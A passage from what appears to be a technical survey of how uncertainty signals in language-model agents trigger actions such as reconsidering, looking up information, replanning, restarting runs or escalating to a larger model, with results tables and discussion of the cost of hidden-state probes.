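| Reconsidering when confidence is low | 72.9 | 38.6 |
| Doubts in memory and reconsidering | 74.3 | 42.9 |

The full method's success rate was 4.8 points higher than that of repeated sampling on ALFWorld and 5.8 points higher on WebShop, but these comparisons do not control for the number of model calls. Zhang and colleagues do report a better trade-off between success and number of calls, and they found that a threshold of about 0.9 worked best. A better test of the signal would compare it with reconsidering equally often at random steps, as Vasudev and colleagues did for their critic.

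Zhang and colleagues state that their method corrected 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. These figures are consistent with the overall gain of 10.7 points on ALFWorld only if both are percentages of all tasks. In that case, the method corrected about 39% of failures and turned about 6% of successes into failures, a far better ratio than the critic achieved. This may be mainly because the agent reconsidered before acting and had an explanation of what to fix. Zhang and colleagues also used larger models, including GPT-5.1, and note that stated confidence is less reliable in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

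In failed runs, the agent's confidence often rose more after reconsidering than it did in successful runs. Reconsidering can therefore make an agent more confident in a bad plan, and a later step that relied on the new confidence would be less likely to catch the mistake.

### Looking something up

In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 1,000 medical questions, giving it extra information when it was unsure. The model wrote out its reasoning and then labeled each answer option true, false or unknown. An "unknown" label triggered a search for that option in SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of medical terms, and the model then judged all of that question's options again. Accuracy on individual options rose from 92.0% to 96.2%.

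Most of the 4.2-point gain came from options the model had already answered, rather than from the "unknown" options that triggered the search. The model labeled only 95 of 3,996 options unknown, and the second round corrected 64 of them, which accounts for 1.6 points. The other 2.6 points came from other options for the same questions. An "unknown" label on one option was therefore a useful sign that the model was having trouble with the whole question.

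It is less certain that the definitions caused the improvement. Asking again without them raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, but this test covered 100 questions. If "unknowns" were as common there as in the full set, at most about ten of those questions would have contained one and triggered a second round.

This trial used the model's written label, but hidden states can trigger the same kind of action. In the study described earlier, a probe decided whether an agent should call a tool. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) compared internal signals for routing in systems that answer questions with retrieved documents. In almost all the models it tested, routers that read hidden states did better than those that read attention weights or MLP outputs. The comparison does not show whether hidden states are also better than token probabilities.

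*Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (Ruffenach, 2026) uses one internal signal to choose among several actions. The model is small and has randomness built into its hidden layers, so repeated passes over the same text can give different results. Depending on the model's uncertainty, a controller makes the prediction directly, runs more passes, uses a retrieval-style aid or abstains. Ruffenach reports that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, but the task was predicting the next word of short stories, which is far simpler than an agent's work.

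### Replanning and restarting

Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, designed a method for agents whose hidden states are not accessible. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, reads the agent's output and calculates the probability it would have assigned to each token. A simple classifier uses these probabilities to estimate the chance that the next tool call will succeed. If that chance is too low, a gate blocks the call and asks the agent for a new plan.

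On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, this method predicted failed calls with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.82 for a classifier that used the agent's token probabilities. Without training to align the draft model with the agent, the method scored only 0.61.

The method worked better with separate features for reasoning and action tokens, which raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.76. In a sample of 250 successful and 250 failed actions, the draft model's entropy was higher for failures during the reasoning but lower for failures within the tool call itself. Averaging over the whole step partly cancels these differences. A rule such as "stop when entropy is high" could also miss the calls most likely to fail. One possible explanation for the lower entropy in failed calls is that an agent without information about the project writes a conventional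 call, which a small model can easily predict but which does not match the actual files.

The gate reduced errors and costs but did not help the agent solve more tasks:

| Measure | SWE-bench Verified | DA-Code (data science) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed calls, without and with the gate | 21%, 15% | 14%, 6% |
| Tasks solved, without and with the gate | 49%, 44% | 64%, 63% |
| Change in tokens per task | −14% | −19% |
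| Failing calls blocked | 72% | 69% |
| Working calls blocked | 14% | 16% |

Most calls work, so even a low false-alarm rate blocks many working calls. At these rates, out of 100 calls on SWE-bench Verified, the gate would block about 15 that would have failed and 11 that would have worked. On DA-Code, the figures would be about 10 and 14. Tokens per solved task fell by about 18% on DA-Code but only 4% on SWE-bench Verified. All these results come from single runs, so the five-point drop in solved tasks might be due to chance.

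A more drastic response is to stop the whole run. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* uses a text-reading monitor with 0.6 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of tokens saved when each monitor could stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. AgentStop is an earlier monitor that uses token probabilities along with token counts and repeated steps:

| Agent's model | Text monitor | AgentStop | Number of steps only |
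|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| Gemma4-31B | 14.6 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0 | Not possible | 12.0 |

A rule that only counted steps achieved 56% to 75% of the text monitor's savings, because failed runs tend to be longer. Any hidden-state monitor for coding agents should have to beat this rule.

The researchers then restarted the stopped runs. With a looser limit of 25% on wrongly stopped runs, restarting Qwen3.6-27B from scratch raised the share of solved tasks only from 66.6% to 66.8% and used 18.2% more tokens than not intervening. Letting the new run inspect and reuse the stopped run's code changes, but not its reasoning, raised the share to 71.8% and used 43.8% more tokens.

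The formula for interruptions explains the difference. Per 100 tasks, restarting from scratch turned about 4.6 failures into successes but 4.4 successes into failures. Keeping the earlier changes turned about 6.6 failures into successes and only 1.4 successes into failures. The monitor was just as accurate in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from changing the action.

The effect of intervening also depends on how strong the agent is. The same study tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 watched for mistakes and gave the agent written advice. This raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. The stronger agent already succeeded on more tasks, so there were fewer failures for the advice to fix and more successes it could disrupt.

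These restarts all used extra tokens, so they do not show that restarting is the best use of a fixed budget. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) gave coding agents a shared limit of 75,000 tokens and restarted runs that scored below the median after 20,000. Letting every run continue solved more tasks than restarting the low-scoring ones in all four settings, which agrees with the replay experiments on stopping runs early.

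### Escalating to a stronger model

To save compute, a small model can answer most questions and pass the rest to a larger one. The signal has to identify questions that the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right, because escalating questions that are too hard for both wastes compute. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested semantic entropy with Gemma-3 models of 1 and 12 billion parameters on 250 school math problems. Its AUROC was 0.871 for predicting the small model's errors, but only 0.734 for predicting errors that the large model would fix.

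The small model alone answered 37.2% of the questions correctly and the large one 48.4%. Escalating the 56% of questions with the highest semantic entropy to the large model raised accuracy to 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random. The combination beat the large model because the small one was right on some questions that the large one got wrong. The 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy is unusually low, perhaps because the researchers limited answers to 256 tokens. Truncated answers would tend to be inconsistent and wrong, which would make semantic entropy look more useful than it is.

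The approach also failed on cost at first. If one answer from the small model costs 1 unit and one from the large model costs 12, ten samples plus escalation cost

10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per question

while always using the large model costs 12. Reducing the number of samples to five solved this. The total cost fell to between 9.8 and 11.6 units, with accuracy at least as high as the large model's.

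Question difficulty can mislead here too. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question scored 0.839 and 0.830. A developer could have made about as good decisions on these problems without sampling the model.

Pishehvar and colleagues tried a hidden-state probe that greatly improved ranking, raising AUROC from 0.733 to 0.895. Accuracy at a 30% escalation rate, the result that matters to users, rose only about four points, from 57.7% to 61.5%.

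A probe can also choose which model will answer a question before any model starts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used hidden states to divide questions among five models. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 93.3% as the permitted cost increased 2.7-fold. On the MATH problem set, accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 93.1% as the cost increased almost fivefold. These figures show how accuracy rises with cost, but the probe's value depends on how much it improves accuracy over random routing at the same cost.

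The advantage of a hidden-state probe may disappear when the questions change. *EpiArb* (2026) studied a fast model that chooses among fixed options and can pass a question to a slower model. A probe worked well on questions like those used to set it up, but on different questions it only matched the margin, a simple confidence score taken directly from the model's output.

### Who can read hidden states, and at what cost

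Only someone who runs a model can read its hidden states directly, whether that is the company behind a closed model or anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware. Grotov and Malykh point out that the most capable deployed agents use closed models whose providers expose neither the hidden states nor the scores behind the token probabilities. AgentStop could not monitor Gemini 3 Flash for the same reason.

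For developers who have access to the hidden states, a linear probe adds almost no computation. Llama-3.1-8B performs about 16 billion operations per token, while a probe on one of its hidden states needs about 8,000. Storage depends on how many hidden states the developer saves. At two bytes per number, each takes up about 8 kilobytes. The coding runs that Grotov and Malykh used for training averaged about 65 turns and 54,000 tokens. For a run of that length, saving one layer's hidden state at the end of each turn would take about half a megabyte, while saving it at every token would take more than 400 megabytes.

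The larger burdens are engineering and data collection. The serving software has to pass the hidden states to the probe while the model is running, or the developer must process the text a second time to recover them. Someone also has to collect labeled runs, and repeat at least part of that work whenever a new version of the model changes its hidden states. A provider could do all this itself and let customers use the resulting risk score without seeing the hidden states.

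Text monitors need more compute to run but are easier to move between models. The draft model takes about 100 milliseconds per step on a data-center GPU, plus about 50 GPU-hours of training. After training on runs by a Qwen model, it predicted failed calls by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.76 after training on Claude's own runs and 0.60 with no training. The monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* was trained only on Qwen3.6-27B and needed just a new alarm threshold to work on Gemini 3 Flash. A new threshold would not make a probe trained on Qwen's hidden states work on Gemini, even if Google provided access to Gemini's hidden states, because the two models represent information differently.
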